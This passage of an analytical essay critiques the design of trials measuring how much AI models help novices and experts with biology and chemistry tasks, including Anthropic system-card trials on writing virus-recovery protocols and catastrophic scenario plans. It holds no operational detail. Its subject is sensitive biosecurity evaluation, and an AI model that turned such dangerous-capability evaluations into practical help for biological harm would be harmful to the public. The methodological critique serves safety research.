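Some results suggest a smaller benefit. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. These steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result in the last row of the table is statistically significant, but it leaves out everyone who stopped attending. A modest benefit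 is the most likely explanation for these results, though no single one establishes it.

### What the internet group didn't share

AI users in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, while control participants couldn't ask anyone a question. The measured uplift therefore includes any benefit AI users got simply from putting their questions into words.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. An expectancy effect would probably have lowered morale in both groups, for opposite reasons, but both reported similar effort and frustration throughout. This is some evidence that beliefs didn't distort the result much. However, the researchers first asked about beliefs in the second week, when participants had already used their tools, so there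 is no record of what people expected when they learned which group they were in.

The total uplift in completion was small or absent, so any nonspecific effects were also small, unless harmful advice cancelled them out.

Two features make the result harder to apply to other users. The treatment changed partway through, as the AI group got new models, including GPT-5 in August. And 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of failed experiments. A researcher who worked on the trial stresses in a METR post (2026) that such trials measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants use it. Heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, but that comparison isn't randomized, and people who struggle may ask for more help.

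### Reading the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice. The researchers concentrated on choosing the right materials from a supplied list, a decision that requires no manual skill.

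The original analysis suggested that almost everyone got this right, since 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the correct ones. But many had requested several kinds and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture:

| Stage, AI group only | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
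| Succeeded | 12 |

If 56 people had a real chance of success, 12 successes is a rate of 21%, and clumsy technique looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 did, the rate is 41%, which would mean about 25 successes among all 60. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well on paper may also have been better in the laboratory, but better advice could still plausibly have raised the success rate a lot.

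A comparison between groups can't show why uplift is near zero. The model may have had no useful advice to give, the users may have asked the wrong questions, or bad advice may have cancelled out good advice. Transcripts help distinguish these cases. They also let researchers send old prompts to new models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts, so a future trial might find more uplift. However, replaying a prompt tests one reply at a time, and a better reply would have led the user to write a different next message.

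The transcripts can't show what the same people would have done without the model. In the AI group, 27 of 60 (45%) used the wrong materials. If 45% of the internet group did too, the bad advice left AI users no worse off than a search engine would have. If only 20% did, the models were harmful at this stage. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that measure has the same flaw the reanalysis found.

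The researchers stored participants' notebooks, so someone could recode the internet group's choices in the same way. Recoding would cost very little compared with the $1.9 million trial, and it would allow an estimate of how much difference the bad advice made.

### A much larger effect at the keyboard

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, worked with SecureBio on a study that used the same kind of control and models from the same period but got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered difficult biology questions or did computational tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times, which is a large effect. The paper's headline figure, that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds.

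The control was better matched than "internet only" suggests. Participants in both conditions had to keep notes in a new document for each task, and they recorded their best guess and their confidence at regular intervals. So control participants also had a reason to stop and write, although nobody told them to explain their reasoning. Most participants doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

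The large number of answers came from relatively few participants. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Alternating risks carry-over, since anything the ten learned from a model could have helped them on later questions without it and made uplift look too small.

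The paper acknowledges that participants' expectations may have affected the result, and says that no placebo for an AI model exists. An older model or a chat partner with stock replies could have served as an imperfect one. The missing control matters less than usual here, because the researchers also tested the models alone. On a molecular-biology test, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for the novices who used them. On a broader set of laboratory questions, models alone scored 61% and the novices 42%.

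I would credit the models' content with most of this uplift, even without a sham group. The models alone answered enough multiple-choice questions correctly to account for the novices' gains, and those scores don't depend on anyone hoping for help or explaining a problem. For nonspecific effects to account for most of the gain, a chat without content would have had to roughly triple the accuracy of people who knew little biology and were already taking notes. That isn't plausible, because explaining a question rarely supplies a fact that someone has never learned.

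One exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The novices may have combined the models' answers well, but a few also found questions from the test online. The other exception is a long virology task, on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so AI users gained little from a model that could find or recall the relevant facts. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of providing the paper.

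The difference between this study and the laboratory trial probably comes from the tasks. A novice can submit a model's answer to a written question without understanding it. In the laboratory, she has to recognise bad advice, choose materials and carry out the work herself. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

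### An older model as a control

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, describes a trial with a more useful set of comparisons. Biologists with PhD-level training but no bioweapons experience had 16 hours, spread over up to three days, to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point scoring guide with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole protocol fail.

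| Group | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Shown only in a chart |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an older model | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 protocols | 4.0 |

The internet group's average score is the most important number for calculating uplift and the hardest to find. The card's text reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group, but it doesn't give that average. An outside summary, *Section 2*, reads the average scores from the card's chart as 0.27 for the internet group and 0.68 for the model working alone, where 1 is a perfect score. These are shares of the points available, so subtracting them from the failure counts would be meaningless. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by printing the averages and their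 margins of error in a table.

The comparison with the Opus 4.6 group isolates the effect of the model's content better than the comparison with the internet group, which could also reflect the effects of putting the problem into words and expecting help. If people used both models in the same way, those two effects mostly cancel, and the difference of 2.3 critical failures comes from the newer model's better content.

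That conclusion needs some caution, partly because Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned people to these groups at random or whether they knew which model they had. It says the Mythos Preview group used a version without safeguards but doesn't say this of the Opus 4.6 group. If the older model sometimes refused, part of the difference could come from refusals rather than knowledge. The groups were also small, and a trial with 12 people in one group and 10 in the other can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Anthropic says the new model's protocols were better "on average" than the older model's but doesn't say the difference was significant.

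The five protocols that the model wrote alone are better evidence of its contribution. They ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols from people who used the same model, so trained biologists added nothing detectable to what it could do by itself. As in the Scale AI study, the quality of the content could explain the users' scores without any effect from the form of the session.

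However, the model had extra tools in those runs, which somebody at Anthropic had to set up. The runs also don't rule out that explaining the task would have helped the internet group. If a biologist would have caught the same mistakes by writing in a notebook, crediting the model with the whole improvement would overstate what people lose without it.

Adding an older-model group to a trial is relatively cheap. METR reports that most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are available. But each group needs enough people. Splitting the 153 laboratory participants into three groups would have left 51 in each, with about three completions per group at the observed rates. An older-model group makes more sense when the outcome is a detailed score, as in Anthropic's trial, than when almost everyone fails.

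### Comparing one trial with the next

Anthropic's earlier trials had different control groups, and the results are a good warning about comparing models across trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports three results from protocol-writing trials. Dividing each AI group's average score by the reported uplift gives the control group's score:

| Model | Average score with the model | Reported uplift | Implied control score |
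|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 0.34 |

The control group in the Opus 4.5 trial did better than the one in the Opus 4 trial, probably in part because it had four days instead of two. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above 2 times would be an important sign of increased capability. It correctly compared each model with the control group from that model's own trial, and the uplift for Opus 4.5 did not exceed 2 times. With the control group from the Opus 4 trial, it would have been 2.4 times.

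Even the correct figure of 1.97 is too close to 2 to be conclusive. Only 10 people used the model and 11 were in the control group, so replacing a few participants could have moved the ratio above 2.

Ratios can also make unequal gains look similar. Opus 4.5 users scored 0.33 above their controls, a gain 50% larger than the 0.22 for Opus 4 users. The ratios, 1.97 and 1.82, are almost equal because the Opus 4 controls scored lower. A report should give both groups' averages so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

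Differences in critical failures between trials may not be due to the model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports an average of 5.6 critical failures for people who used Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those who used the newer Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 working hours, but the Opus 4.5 group had up to four days to use them and the Opus 4.6 group had up to three. People with more days can sleep on a problem or come back to it, and with ten people per group, a difference of one failure could also be due to chance. The earlier card gives the Opus 4.5 group's average as 5.8, and neither card explains the change, so readers can't tell whether someone graded the protocols again or corrected an error.

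Anthropic also changed its standard for a worrying result. In November 2025, an average below 4.5 critical failures would have counted as an important sign of increased capability. In April 2026, Anthropic required an average below 1.8 for a "notable" result. The average with Mythos Preview was 4.3, which would have met only the November standard.

There are reasons for a stricter standard. One critical failure already ruins a protocol, and in November Anthropic had called its thresholds highly conservative and said it might revise them. The two cards also used the trial as evidence about different levels of danger. But the new rule depends on how good the protocols are, regardless of how much the model contributed. It has no condition about uplift over a control group, so the internet group no longer affects whether Anthropic counts the result as notable.

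### "Uplift trials" that leave the control to the imagination

The Mythos Preview card describes a second uplift trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists used the model to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and how likely each plan was to succeed, but Anthropic doesn't describe a control group.

A grader who judges uplift from a finished plan has to imagine what the biologist would have written without the model. The plan doesn't contain this missing potential outcome. A clever idea in the plan may have come from the model, the biologist, or a paper she would have found anyway.

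Even without that comparison, the trial shows that the model didn't enable anyone in it to write a workable plan, because all ten plans had serious problems. If a quarter of similar people could write a workable plan with the model, there would be only about a 6% chance that all ten would fail. The trial therefore gives moderate evidence against a high success rate, but it can't show how much the model improved the plans.

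Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a similar trial with five teams of three. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and someone skilled at using AI models. This arrangement was sensible because many participants don't know how to get the best out of a model. But April's participants had used an older model and worked in a different arrangement, so any improvement could have come from the new model, the new teammates or both.

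The June teams reported moderate to high uplift in most parts of the work. Such self-reports are especially weak evidence here, since experienced programmers in an earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Again, every plan had critical gaps, but five failures are weaker evidence than ten. If 45% of teams could produce a workable plan, all five teams would still fail about one time in twenty.

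The same card reports a chemistry trial that did have a control group. Seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no scores. A three-person control group can reveal a very large difference. If all seven AI users beat all three controls, the probability of that ranking by chance alone would be 1 in 120. But three people are too few for a useful estimate of the size of the difference, because one unusually good or bad chemist accounts for a third of the control average.

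In another exercise, six teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an AI expert, designed ways to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. All six teams had access to the model. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team, and Anthropic suggests that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

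To support that claim, the researchers would need to know how large the difference between specialists and generalists was without the model, but the exercise included no teams working without AI. The ranking is also less surprising than it sounds, because two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five if specialists and generalists were equally good. The results are consistent with a model that makes up for missing expertise, but also with specialists having no advantage on this task to begin with.

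Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours for the teams. Only the 16 hours were measured. The trial had no control group working without AI, so the 72.5 days are a guess. The model saved a great deal of time even if that guess is five times too high, but the trial doesn't support a precise figure for the speed-up.

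The cyber chapters of the April and June cards focus on what the models can do by themselves, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether safeguards stop misuse. When a model can carry out an entire attack, the user's explanations and expectations have little effect on the result, but researchers still need to compare the model with the tools attackers already have. For attacks that still need a person to choose targets or recover from errors, researchers would need a human trial with the same kinds of control as in biology.

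### Which claims survive

| Study | Shared with the control group | What else differed | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week laboratory trial | AI lesson, laboratory hours, blinded measurement | Prompts, replies, beliefs about AI | Mid-2025 models didn't make novices several times as likely to complete the core tasks |
| Computer-based biology study | Internet, note-taking, regular guesses | Prompts, replies, beliefs about AI | The models' content probably caused most of a large gain |
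| April protocol trial, new model against internet | Task and working hours | Prompts, replies, beliefs about AI | People with the model wrote better protocols, all with critical failures |
| April protocol trial, new model against old | Also prompts and replies | Possibly refusals and knowledge of the model | The new model's content probably adds something, by an uncertain amount |
| April and June scenario trials | No control group described | Not applicable | No plan was free of serious gaps |
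| June chemistry trial | Task | Prompts, replies, beliefs about AI | The model group did better, by an unknown amount |

### One extra hour

The April protocol trial could become much more informative without adding participants. All 28 people would first spend an hour with a search engine, write a rough version of the protocol, and write down which part of it is most likely to fail and why. Anthropic would then randomly assign them to groups. The internet group would answer the same questions again every day, because AI users keep explaining the task in their prompts.

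Adding a simple notebook control to the internet group's search engine would give that group, like the AI users, a reason to describe their plan.

The first draft would also serve as a pre-test. If drafts strongly predicted final protocols, six control participants could be about as informative as twelve. The benefit would probably be smaller, because the model alone did about as well as its users, which suggests that a biologist's starting skill may have little effect on what she submits with AI. The pre-test would still help most in the comparison with a six-person group, which is the weakest part of the trial.

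Like any stronger control in a safety trial, the change could make the danger look smaller. Anthropic could also keep an ordinary search group if it could recruit more biologists. The extra hour wouldn't equalise participants' expectations, because they would still know whether they had a model.

Graders should mark the first drafts and final protocols together, in random order and without group labels. If the internet group's protocols barely improved over three days of searching and explaining, while the Mythos Preview group's protocols lost most of their critical failures, explaining would be unlikely to be the cause of that improvement. If the internet group's protocols improved half as much as the Mythos Preview group's, Anthropic would have a reason to pay for a larger trial with a separate group for written explanations.
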